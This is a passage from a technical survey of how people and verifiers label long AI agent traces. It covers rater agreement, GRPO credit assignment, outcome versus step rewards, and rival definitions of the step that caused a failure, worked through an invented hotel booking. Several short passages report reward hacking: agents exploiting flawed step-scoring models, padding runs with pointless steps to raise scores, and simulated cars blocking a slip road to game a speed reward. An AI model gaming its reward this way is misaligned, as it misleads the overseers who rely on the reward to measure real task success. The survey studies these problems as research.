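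A list of criteria doesn't guarantee that raters agree. The raters in CUAVerifierBench also had one, but their scores gave the same pass or fail result for only 68.9% of traces. They had to decide how many points a partly successful search deserved and whether the agent had made a reasonable effort. In MKA, an expert had already solved the task and written down what a correct answer looked like. A similar criterion for the hotel booking would be "the total charged to the card is no more than 300 dollars", and everyone who checked the card statement would give the same answer.

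Singh and colleagues adopted GDPval's way of calculating agreement, and both studies used experienced professionals to judge work such as spreadsheets and reports. The tasks and the people were different, so the gap between 71% and 99.8% isn't a controlled result. But it suggests that the wording of the question affects agreement more than any general unreliability in experts does.

Writing such criteria takes a lot of work. An expert spent three to eight hours on each MKA task, including gathering the files, producing a model solution and writing an average of 71 criteria. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take 3,000 to 8,000 hours. Each task needs this work only once, since the same criteria apply to every attempt, but that's still a lot of time to spend on tasks that the agent will attempt only a few times.

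The criteria also leave things out, because whoever writes them can't foresee everything an agent might do wrong. In one trace from Rosset and colleagues, the task was to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, but the agent also put the part in a shopping cart, which a list written in advance is unlikely to mention. Factual checks don't cover whether a report is persuasive or slides are pleasant to read, two of the qualities the GDPval experts disagreed on. The MKA experts graded the finished files, so their near-perfect agreement doesn't extend to how the agent produced them.

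Someone also has to combine the marks into an overall verdict. Singh and colleagues give each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 and report the weighted share that the work meets. They don't report how many tasks meet every criterion, because a single minor miss would fail the whole task. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the weights. The task's author and a second expert decide what matters before rating begins, and later raters can't challenge their decisions. If those two experts have misjudged what users want, three raters can agree on every criterion and still give bad work a high score.

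### Showing raters a verifier's reasons

Another way to reduce oversights is to show raters an automated verifier's findings. After the raters in CUAVerifierBench had given their own verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the verdict, scores and reasoning of the team's verifier and asked whether they agreed. The raters changed 34 outcome verdicts, or 16.6% of the total, 31 of them from success to failure.

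One rater described several of these changes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The rater trusted its choice because it had set the right filters and sorted by price, but the results showed a cheaper car. In another, the agent found a set of neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. In a third, it described the services at several parcel shops. The services sounded right to the rater, but none appeared in any screenshot. Another person could confirm these oversights from the trace. In each case, competent work earlier in the run had made the rater less careful about the result.

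The raters may also have deferred to the verifier. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved towards its verdict. Nearly all went from success to failure, but this doesn't help to separate the two explanations, because raters who gave in without thinking would also have changed mostly successes into failures. The verifier was much stricter than the raters. It had failed 62% of the runs that they had passed as a group and passed only 5% of those that they had failed.

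The raters didn't always defer to the verifier. As a group, they disagreed with it on 21% of traces before seeing its reasons and still disagreed on 9% afterwards. Together with the checkable examples, this suggests that many of the changes were real corrections. But the examples come from one rater, and the verifier's developers chose to publish them. Some raters might also have found their mistakes by rechecking the traces without the verifier's reasons.

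A better experiment would have some raters reread the trace without the verifier's reasons. It would give others a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation, to see how many accept it. Rosset and colleagues report neither test.

The second stage did little to bring raters into agreement with each other. They disagreed about the outcome of 21 traces before it and 18 after it, so raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. But kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The raters had become stricter, and they are more likely to agree by chance when one verdict is more common. The published figures imply that the share of passes dropped from about 39% to 25%, which raised chance agreement from 53% to 63%.

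The effect on agreement between the verifier and the raters' combined verdict was much larger, with kappa rising from 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues say their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but for outcomes that comparison uses the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's reasons. On the original labels, the verifier's kappa of 0.39 was well below the 0.57 between two people. The revised labels may well be more accurate, and a developer could reasonably train on them, but a fair test of the verifier needs labels from people who haven't seen its verdicts.

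## What one label for a whole trace says about its steps

The argument's third premise is that a verdict on a whole trace doesn't show which step was at fault. This is true of a single trace, but training uses thousands, and comparing their verdicts can help identify faulty steps. How much it helps depends on the number of traces, their length and how the steps combine to produce the result.

### Equal credit for every step

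Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for training language models on rewards. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that trace more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the agent tries to book the hotel eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

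As Zhang points out, GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. In the failed booking, the mistaken price at step 9 gets −0.58, and so do the harmless tram search at step 15 and all the competent steps around them. If one of the two successful runs also wasted a step on tram times, that step gets +1.73.

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes adding rewards for individual steps that pass a separate check. Two failed bookings could then receive different scores if only one had found a suitable hotel.

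### Averaging over many traces

Giving every step equal credit can still work, because good steps appear more often in successful traces. Suppose the agent reads the price correctly in half of its runs. It succeeds in 40% of those runs and in 10% of the others, so its overall success rate is 25%, as before. A correct reading then gets a mean advantage of about +0.35, and a mistaken one gets about −0.35. The tram search has no effect on the result, so its advantage averages zero.

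About 30 traces, 15 of each kind, are enough to make this 30-point gap in success rates twice its standard error. A step that changes the success rate by only three points needs about 3,300 traces to reach the same ratio, because the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the effect.

Longer traces tend to contain more steps with small effects. In the simplest model, the result is the sum of equal and independent contributions, one from each step. When we measure the effect of one step, the others act as noise, so a 100-step task needs roughly ten times as many traces as a 10-step task. Zhang states that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but doesn't fully derive the figure. The figure fits this simple model, in which one step in 100 accounts for 1% of the variation in the result. But in the hotel booking, reading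 the price and paying matter far more than the other 38 steps, and averaging would pick out those two from far fewer traces.

The numbers are much worse if a run succeeds only when every step is sound. If each step is sound 95% of the time, a 40-step run succeeds 13% of the time, and about two-thirds of groups of eight runs contain at least one success. A 100-step run succeeds 0.6% of the time. About 95% of groups of eight such runs contain no success, so the developer has paid for those traces without getting any training signal from them.

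There is some experimental evidence that giving every step equal credit fails over several turns. Zhang cites work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which a standard algorithm with one reward per episode didn't learn effective multi-turn behaviour, while their own method, which assigns credit at more than one level, did. But developers have also trained capable agents on outcome rewards alone, so equal credit can work, though it is often wasteful.

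### How much information a label carries

Information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on the training algorithm. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A rater who never makes mistakes and passes half of all traces therefore supplies one bit per label. Mistakes reduce this. If the rater is wrong with probability e, a balanced label carries at most

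1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

A label carries about 0.33 bits of information if its error rate is 17.6%, the rate estimated earlier for experts comparing finished work. If only a quarter of the traces deserve to pass, this falls to about 0.25 bits, because the verdict is easier to guess in advance.

Picking out one step from 40 takes log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. At 0.33 bits per label, that requires at least 17 labels. Picking out one step from 100 requires at least 21.

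These figures are lower bounds on the number of labels a developer would need. To get close to the bound, each label would have to come from a run designed to rule out half of the steps that could still be at fault. Ordinary runs differ in dozens of ways at once, so much of the information in their labels is unrelated to the faulty step. Asking 17 people to judge the same failed trace wouldn't help, because they could all agree that it failed without showing where.

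However, training only has to make the agent less likely to confuse a nightly price with a total. The averages above can do that even if nobody identifies the faulty step in each trace, such as step 9 here.

### How preference learning divides a label among steps

A reward model can score each step separately even if raters compare only whole traces. The standard method follows Christiano and colleagues, who scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards at each moment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the same rule to complete runs and puts the totals for the two runs being compared into the Bradley-Terry formula.

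Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 2 for the trace the rater chose and 3 for the one she rejected. It therefore gives her choice a probability of only 27%. Training raises the predicted reward of every step in the chosen trace and lowers that of every step in the rejected trace, all with the same weight of 0.73. If both traces contain an identical step, the two adjustments cancel. As with GRPO, training can distinguish between the remaining steps only by using other comparisons.

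Because the labels depend only on each trace's total score, they cannot separate the contributions of some steps. If every run that reads the price correctly also pays the right amount, the model can credit the reading, the payment or both and fit the raters' choices equally well. This matters once the agent starts to behave differently, for example by reading the price correctly and then booking the wrong dates.

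Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues resolve part of this ambiguity by assuming that people who write reward functions are usually too generous to some bad behaviour. They use comparisons to repair a reward that a person has written. When a comparison contradicts that reward, their algorithm favours lowering the score of the rejected run over raising the score of the preferred one. In one of their tasks, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway, and the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Cars trained on this reward block the slip road, which keeps the motorway traffic fast. On a set of such tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons came from a simulated rater, and the researchers suspect that the difficulty of assigning credit over whole runs caused some of the noise in their results.

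Raters could compare short segments instead, as they did in 2017. If the segments are ten steps long, each verdict covers ten steps of a trace instead of 40. But adding up rewards within a segment may not reflect how people judge it. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a successful booking. In one segment, the agent narrows the list to affordable hotels. In the other, it pays a non-refundable deposit that makes staying within budget impossible. Neither segment has earned any reward yet, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts that raters will choose at random, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

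Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed a model based on regret, which measures how much a segment has reduced the best result still available. Where chance plays no part, it can be written as

regret = best total available at the start − (reward earned in the segment + best total still available at the end)

Narrowing the list has a regret of 0, because a successful booking is still possible, while paying the deposit has a regret of 1. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox's group found that regret predicted people's choices between segments better than the sum of rewards did. When chance plays no part and both runs begin and end in the same state, regret and the sum of rewards predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole runs partly for this reason, and accepted that credit would be harder to assign.

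A segment of a language agent's trace can also be hard to judge without the earlier steps. A two-second clip of a simulated robot shows nearly everything a rater needs to know about its balance and movement. But a segment covering steps 20 to 29 of the hotel booking shows the agent correctly concluding that 180 dollars is below a 300-dollar limit. The rater would also need step 9 to see the problem, and once she has read everything before the segment, it has saved her little time.

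### The theoretical case for outcome labels

The strongest challenge to the third premise is a theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025). In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they proved that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The extra data needed may grow with the square or cube of the task's length, for example, but it doesn't double with every added step.

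Their method takes a set of traces, each with only a total reward. It finds the step-reward function whose sums best match those totals, uses the function to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward at every step. When the fitted rewards are used to predict how well a new agent will do, the error is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log N / n)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of traces. C measures how well the data cover the new agent's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes a particular action in a particular situation and how often the old agent, which produced the data, did so.

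C can be small even when the ratio for whole traces is very large. Suppose the old agent tosses a coin between two actions at each of 40 steps, while the new agent always takes the first, and the choices don't affect which situation comes next. The new agent takes each action at most twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the old agent would produce the new agent's complete run only once in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) attempts. Earlier analyses of learning from preferences mostly relied on the ratio for whole traces, but Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough.

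The result is surprising because a fitted function could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount and still get the total right. Jia and colleagues' proof uses the fact that many traces pass through the same situation, with different steps before and after it. If the errors before that point varied a lot from trace to trace, they could not cancel against the errors in every continuation, and the totals would no longer fit. A good fit to the totals therefore limits how much the errors in each part of a trace can vary.

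The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The old agent collected all the data in advance.
- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and the true step-reward function is among the candidates.
- Each recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next.
- The data cover the new agent's behaviour, so C is not too large.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but the bound gains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. If V is 5, the factor is about 22,000. The bound then guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes, although actual learning may go much better.

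The assumption about states causes the most trouble for language agents. A language model's state is usually everything in its context, and after a few steps hardly any two traces share the same one. Jia and colleagues concede that in this case their step-level measure "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", the ratio that could reach 2⁴⁰. A neural network can treat similar contexts alike, which probably explains much of the success of outcome rewards in practice, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that success.

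The assumption that step rewards add up to the total also matters. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated that, when it holds, the penalty for replacing step rewards with one total is exactly one extra factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid. When a run counts as a success only if every step succeeds, they proved that a learner may need a number of traces that grows as 2^H. In the coin-tossing example, if only one sequence of 40 choices led to success, practically every trace in the data would be a failure, and the labels would contain almost no information. Many agent tasks fall between these two cases, such as the hotel booking, which can still succeed after a failed tram search but not after an overpayment.

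An agent's success rate is a more practical guide to whether outcome labels are enough. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed a simplified language model with one correct response to each prompt. If the model already gives that response reasonably often, outcome rewards can efficiently make it more likely. If the model does hardly better than random guessing, the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the length of the response, a problem that rewarding every step avoids. Their model is much simpler than a working agent, but GRPO has the same weakness when every attempt in a group fails. An agent that books the right hotel in two out of eight attempts can probably learn from outcome labels, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will need help with its intermediate steps.

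Agents usually gather new traces as they train, which the first theorem doesn't cover. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar positive result for that setting, again under conditions on coverage. They also constructed two-step problems in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of features that determine the reward grows. They showed that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the agent may get stuck where new traces no longer correct the model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of future actions together.

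These theorems hold whether a person or a script supplies the outcome, so they give no reason to prefer automated verdicts to human ones.

### Asking raters about each step

An alternative is to have people label individual steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of mathematical solutions that a language model had written. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 step labels. Lightman's group trained a model to predict these labels and used its scores to judge complete solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits PRM800K with showing that labels for individual steps can improve reasoning.

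*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this worked about 8% better than training on final answers, and estimates that the gain was equal to that from using about eight times the training compute. The comparison tested how well the labels worked for checking finished solutions, so it doesn't show how well they would work as a reward during training. The labels on final answers also cost very little, because a program could check the answers.

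For agents, 800,000 step labels would cover only 20,000 traces of 40 steps, or about 4% of the 512,000 traces in the training run costed earlier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a smaller example, a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps, where step supervision requires 12 expert judgements per case and outcome supervision requires one.

Evidence from mathematics since 2023 also suggests that step labels are often unnecessary. Zhang describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with rewards only for correct final answers and obtained a model capable of long chains of reasoning. Other researchers still score steps, but compute the scores automatically instead of paying people for them.

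*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to score steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and that an agent rewarded with those scores can learn to exploit the models' mistakes. Adding up the scores can also favour the wrong solution. Suppose one solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has three steps that each score 0.8. The first has the higher sum, 2.8 against 2.4, although its last step is almost certainly wrong. An agent trained on sums can also raise its score by adding safe but pointless steps. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose method Zhang describes, instead judge a solution by its worst remaining step, which would favour the second one.

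*PRPO* (2026) objects that this discards most of the information in the other scores. It also argues that training on step rewards alone can collapse even when the scores are accurate, because fluctuating rewards push the model in conflicting directions. It therefore combines step rewards with the outcome reward. A developer who pays for step labels would still need a judgment of the whole trace.

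It is also unclear how well the experience with mathematics carries over to agents. A rater can check a line of algebra using only the lines above it, and a wrong line remains wrong even if a later mistake cancels it out. A tool call, however, acts on a website or a computer whose condition the log may not fully record. The same click can succeed on one day and fail on another because the site has changed. Zhang shows that when outcomes depend on such hidden conditions, a rater may not be able to tell from a log of text, actions and results even whether an action helped or did harm. Of the 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in detail, 32 addressed the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps, more than addressed any other difficulty.

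The hotel booking has several steps that raters could reasonably label in different ways. At step 15, the tram search was sensible to try but returned an error. At step 22, the agent correctly compared 180 with 300, but one of the figures was wrong. One rater might approve step 22 because it followed from what the agent had written down, while another might reject it because a careful agent would have reopened the listing before relying on the price. A developer who wants consistent step labels has to write rules for such cases before the rating starts.

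## What it means for a step to have caused a failure

Researchers who study failed agent runs have written conflicting rules for choosing the step at fault. The third premise is therefore partly a matter of definition. Two raters can understand a trace equally well and still name different steps because they define causing a failure differently.

The hotel booking shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose we could stop the run at any point and let the same agent finish it many times. Before step 9, 70% of those continuations would succeed. (These percentages are assumed and are separate from the success rates used earlier.) After the agent records the nightly price as the price of the whole stay, 45% would succeed, since it may still notice the mistake. The failed tram search at step 15 doesn't change the chance of success. When the budget check at step 22 misses the mistake, the chance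 falls to 8%, because only the payment page can still reveal it. When the agent pays at step 31, the chance falls to zero, assuming the hotel gives no refunds.

The largest loss, 37 percentage points, comes at step 22. The loss is 25 points at step 9 and only 8 at step 31, even though that is when the money leaves the traveller's account.

### The rival definitions

The simplest rule is to treat the first visible mistake as the cause. A rater who skims the log would stop at step 15, where the tram search returns an error, while one who compares every note with its source would stop at step 9.

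Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offered a more exact rule along with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. They start from a failed run and a mistake at step t. They imagine replacing the mistake with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones "to ensure correctness". If the altered run succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the failing step is

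t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

In the hotel booking, a correct reading at step 9 followed by correct actions would have led to success. So would a proper check at step 22 or a refusal to pay at step 31. The errors at all three steps are therefore decisive, and the formula selects the earliest, at step 9.

The labels in Who&When don't always have to match the formula, because the annotators worked from a somewhat different instruction. They were to choose the agent directly responsible for the failure first, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one with the most serious mistake. If one agent had read the price and another had checked the budget, an annotator could reasonably have blamed the second and chosen step 22.

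*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Annotators first mark every failure in a trace, including those the agent later corrects, and then choose the critical one. In the hotel booking, the agent never recovers from the misread price, so the critical failure is step 9. But the paper also calls the critical failure the first "unrecoverable" failure, which suggests that recovery was impossible. By that definition, the critical failure would be step 31.

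Some of the traces Barke and colleagues labelled come from Who&When, so the same run can have two labels. In one run, a team of agents had to find information in a research paper. In Who&When, the failing step is step 3, because the web-browsing agent could not reliably open the documents. Barke and colleagues chose step 33. The coordinating agent had worked around the early problem by giving the work to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the paper and then tried to open a file that didn't exist. They say this made recovery impossible, although an agent that searched its own folders might still have found the download.

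*LongRCA Bench* defines the failing step as the earliest one that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. Steps that only carry an existing mistake forward don't count, so the failing step in the hotel booking is again step 9. The check at step 22 and the payment at step 31 both rely on the wrong price. Under the benchmark's rules, if a planning agent had told a booking agent that the stay cost 180 dollars, that instruction would be the failing step. The booking agent would be at fault only if it had departed from its instructions or added an error of its own.

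One of the benchmark's real traces closely resembles the invented booking. An agent planning a trip recorded several places to stay at steps 73 to 77, each time treating the price for one night as the price for two. Later checks corrected the budget for food and activities but left the accommodation price wrong. The official answer is step 73, where the misreading began. But the traveller's plan used the property recorded at step 74, so correcting step 73 alone would not have prevented the failure. A rater could reasonably choose step 74, but that answer would be marked wrong.

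*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the TraceElephant benchmark, defines the failing step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. By that definition, the failing step in the hotel booking is step 31, because a few continuations would still succeed after step 22. However, the paper adds that if a later component is responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, the failing step is the missed check. In its example, an agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier fails to catch it, so the failing step is the verifier's. By the same reasoning, the hotel booking failed at step 22.

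The formula and the rule can therefore give different answers for the same run. It is also hard to establish that failure was inevitable, because even a long series of failed continuations doesn't prove that success was impossible. If the agent still has an 8% chance of success after step 22, there is about an 8% chance that 30 fresh continuations would all fail. Chen and colleagues built a method that corrects a suspected step and runs the agent again, but they examine only the next three steps. They say that the method tests local responsibility and does not prove that the step decided the whole run.

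*Failure as a Process* avoids having to choose a single step by marking three:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure, judged in hindsight. It need not be the first error in the run.
- Lock-in is the point after which the annotators see no successful recovery.
- The first observable sign is the point at which something in the trace exposes the error.

In the study's example, an agent makes the decisive error at step 4, tries to recover until step 7, when the failure locks in, and discovers the problem at step 14. The researchers call the three steps between the error and lock-in the fix window. They call the seven steps between lock-in and the first sign of the problem the observability lag. Signs can also appear before lock-in, giving the agent a warning while it can still recover.

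For the hotel booking, the three markers are most naturally steps 9, 22 and 31, which gives a fix window of 13 steps and an observability lag of nine. Lock-in is the least certain marker. The agent never tried to correct the price, so a strict annotator could put lock-in at step 9. In the study, "unrecoverable" means only that nobody observed a recovery.

| Definition | Source | Failing step in the hotel booking |
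|---|---|---|
| First visible mistake | Informal rule | 15 for a skimming rater, 9 for a careful one |
| Earliest decisive error | Zhang and colleagues | 9 |
| Earliest failure without recovery | Barke and colleagues | 9 |
| Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | *LongRCA Bench* | 9 |
| Failure becomes inevitable | Chen and colleagues | 31 by the formula, 22 by the rule on missed checks |
| Decisive error, lock-in, first sign | *Failure as a Process* | 9, 22 and 31 |

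Agreeing on a definition helps but doesn't remove all disagreement. The annotators of *LongRCA Bench* used the same definition and still disagreed more often than not about which step caused the failure.

### Hard cases

The three definitions that identify step 9 as the cause lead to different answers in more complicated runs. Suppose the agent also enters the wrong week at step 12, and either mistake is enough to ruin the booking. If we correct only one, the run still fails, so by a strict test neither mistake caused the failure.

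The Who&When formula avoids this result because it also corrects the later actions. Repairing step 9 therefore also repairs step 12, so the altered run succeeds and step 9 is labeled the cause. But the label leaves out the second mistake, at step 12. A developer who used the label to improve how the agent reads prices would find that the agent still booked the wrong week.

Making the later actions correct also means that the formula, taken literally, returns the first mistake of any kind, as long as the task was still possible at that point. Suppose the agent misspelled the hotel's name at step 5 and fixed it at step 6. If we correct the spelling and make everything afterwards correct, the run succeeds. Step 5 therefore meets the condition for a decisive error, and the formula returns it instead of step 9 because it comes earlier. Zhang and colleagues clearly didn't intend this, since they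 say that many mistakes don't lead to failure.

A narrower reading would change later actions only where the correction affects them. The budget check would then use 360 dollars instead of 180, but the week would still be wrong. The misspelling would no longer count as a cause, because correcting it would not save the run. But the first problem would return, because when two mistakes are each sufficient to cause the failure, no single correction works. The rule in *LongRCA Bench* excludes the misspelling more simply, because the agent repaired it, but still returns only one step when there are two sufficient mistakes.

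A list of mistakes would be more useful here than a single step. Barke and colleagues keep a list for every trace that describes and categorizes each failure, and one trace has 22 entries. In the booking with the wrong week, the list would contain both step 9 and step 12, even though only one of them could be the critical failure.

Other mistakes do harm only in combination. The misread price at step 9 did harm only because the check at step 22 missed it, so correcting either step could have saved the run. *LongRCA Bench* assigns the failure to the agent that introduced the mistake, while TraceElephant assigns it to the component that should have caught it. If the label becomes a training signal, an agent penalised only for step 22 may learn to check budgets more carefully but keep misreading prices, and one penalised only for step 9 may never become good at checking.

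A run can also fail without any mistake by an agent. An agent may need a page that blocks automated visitors, for example by asking them to prove that they are human. The Who&When formula cannot identify a step in such a run because there is no wrong action to correct. Under its guideline, annotators nevertheless had to name one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Barke and colleagues have separate categories for blocked access and for technical faults such as an unreachable server, so they can mark the step without blaming the agent's judgment. In about a fifth of the failed runs they took from Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files, the critical failure was a block by a website or a safety policy.

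If no other source has the information, TraceElephant's formula identifies step 1 as the cause, since every continuation was bound to fail. If another site has it, the agent's mistake may have been to keep trying the blocked page. The log alone may not show which is true. Zhang and colleagues say their annotators had to visit the websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

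Definitions that start from a failed run miss errors that luck offsets. Suppose the agent misreads the price, but the hotel applies an unexpected discount at checkout and charges 290 dollars. The run succeeds, so the misreading gets no label, and training on the outcome alone would reward it even though it lowered the chance of success from 70% to 45%. If the agent later booked the wrong week, the run would fail, and annotators using a rule that excludes repaired errors would have to decide whether the discount counts as a repair. The agent didn't correct anything, but the price no longer explains the failure.

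### Credit as a comparison between two actions

Zhang's survey of credit assignment, a separate work from the Who&When paper, defines a step's credit without requiring anyone to name a culprit. It asks how much better or worse a run would be expected to end because the agent took this action instead of another:

credit of action a = expected reward after a − expected reward after a′

Here a′ is a reference action or a random draw from a stated set of alternatives. Both branches start from the same restored state, just before the step. The same agent then continues both, with the same step limit and scoring method. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the credit is the difference between the two branches' chances of success.

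This comparison handles several of the hard cases better than a search for one failing step. Misreading a price still counts as a bad action even if a lucky discount follows, because the comparison averages over everything that might happen next. If a website blocks every route to the answer, all actions have the same expected reward, so they get zero credit. If two mistakes can each ruin the run, both can receive negative credit, but the credit for each will be closer to zero if the agent is likely to make the other mistake anyway.

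The answer still depends on the reference action. Suppose a careful check at step 22, in which the agent reopens the listing, restores the chance of success to 70%. The 45% chance before step 22 then implies that the agent makes such a check in about 60% of continuations and misses the mistake in the rest, since 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.08 is about 0.45. The missed check has three different values, depending on the comparison:

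| Reference action at step 22 | Chance of success after it | Credit of the missed check |
|---|---|---|
| A careful check | 0.70 | −0.62 |
| Whatever this agent usually does | 0.45 | −0.37 |
| No check at all | 0.08 | 0 |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The first row measures how much the agent lost by not checking properly. The middle row is the usual choice in reinforcement learning. It is the single-step counterpart of the advantage that GRPO calculates for a whole trace. The last row shows that a check that misses the mistake is no worse than no check.

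A step's credit depends just as much on the agent that continues the run. Suppose a more cautious agent takes over after step 22 and nearly always compares the payment page with the budget. It might succeed 65% of the time after the missed check and 70% after a careful one. The credit of the missed check, compared with a careful one, would then be −0.05 instead of −0.62. A step can therefore become less harmful as the agent learns to correct its mistakes, so credit calculated early in training may be wrong later.

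If a flawless agent continued the run, steps 9 and 22 would both have zero credit, because that agent would notice the wrong price before paying. Only the payment at step 31 would be harmful, with a credit of −1 compared with refusing to pay. This agrees with TraceElephant's formula, which identifies the point at which even the best continuation fails.

The Who&When comparison is flawed because its two runs differ in more than the step being examined. After that step, the original run continues with the agent's actual actions, which may be wrong, while the corrected run continues with correct ones. Zhang's definition allows correct actions after the step, but only if both runs have them.

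Restoring the state is difficult. Giving a model the same text again recreates what it has read, but not necessarily its exact internal state or the random choices it would have made. Restoring the model also doesn't restore the outside world, including the hotel's prices and free rooms. Zhang therefore recommends that researchers report what they restored and repeat identical branches to see how much the results vary by chance. If the restoration is exact and the conditions match, the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of the step's credit.

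### When a log cannot show whether a step helped

Raters usually have only the log, which may not even show whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical logs, although the same action helps in one and does harm in the other.

For example, a payment page might have two buttons, "pay now" and "pay at the hotel", and an image that shows which one is safe to use. The agent sees the image, but the log records only the page's text, which is always the same. The image marks each button as safe half the time. The agent always chooses the marked button, and every booking succeeds.

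The logs show that the agent pressed each button in half of the runs and that both always worked. They don't show what would have happened if it had pressed the other one. Two possibilities fit the same logs:

| Image recommends | Agent presses | Result | Other button in world A | Other button in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | Pay now | Success | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pay at the hotel | Pay at the hotel | Success | Succeeds | Fails |

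In world A, "pay now" would work every time and "pay at the hotel" only half the time, so the credit of "pay now" relative to the other button is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. In world B the success rates are reversed, and its credit is −0.5. Because the logs are identical, any method that uses only the logs must give the same answer in both worlds, however many logs it has, and will be wrong in at least one of them.

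Saving the image wouldn't be enough either, because the agent never goes against the advice in the image, so the logs don't show what would have happened if it had pressed the other button. To work out an action's credit from ordinary logs, a researcher needs runs in which the agent took each action in the same situation. Among runs with the same recorded situation, the choice of action must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the result. A researcher could test the other button directly by restoring the page and pressing it.

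The example is extreme, and the proof shows only that such cases are possible, not how often they occur. Many mistakes are much easier to recognise, such as a misread price when the log includes the listing. Mistakes are hard to recognise when an action's effect depends on something missing from the log, and this is as true for a model reading the log as for a person.

Fuller logs can reduce uncertainty about which step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs include the agents' outputs but omit much of their input. They judged that in at least 21% of cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those logs. TraceElephant therefore also records the instructions, messages and tool results available to each component when it acted.

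## How well people and models find the failing step

Five research teams have had people identify the failing step in failed agent runs. In one study, two people chose the same step less than half the time, while another study reported almost perfect agreement. Much of this difference comes from what the teams measured and how much help the annotators had.

### How annotators did

Three experts on AI agents labelled the 184 failure logs in Who&When, with one expert labelling each log first. Zhang and colleagues report that the work took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The median log had only 10 steps, but the experts still marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed those cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The percentages measure the experts' confidence, and a confident label can still be wrong. The experts also disagreed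 when they voted on one another's uncertain labels, but those logs were the hardest, so the votes don't measure how often they would disagree on a typical log.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on TraceElephant's 220 failures. The annotators, who each had at least a year's experience building and debugging agent systems, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component at fault and 0.64 for the step. Alpha can only be calculated for traces that at least two people have labelled. The team divided the first-round traces evenly among the annotators, and the paper doesn't give the number that more than one person labelled, so it is unclear how many traces these figures cover.

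Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, labelled traces from coding agents themselves. They worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error, and stopped when the preceding steps contained no error. They had the reference solution for every task and could run the agent's environment to settle doubtful cases. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the traces, and their agreement on the critical step had a kappa of 0.73.

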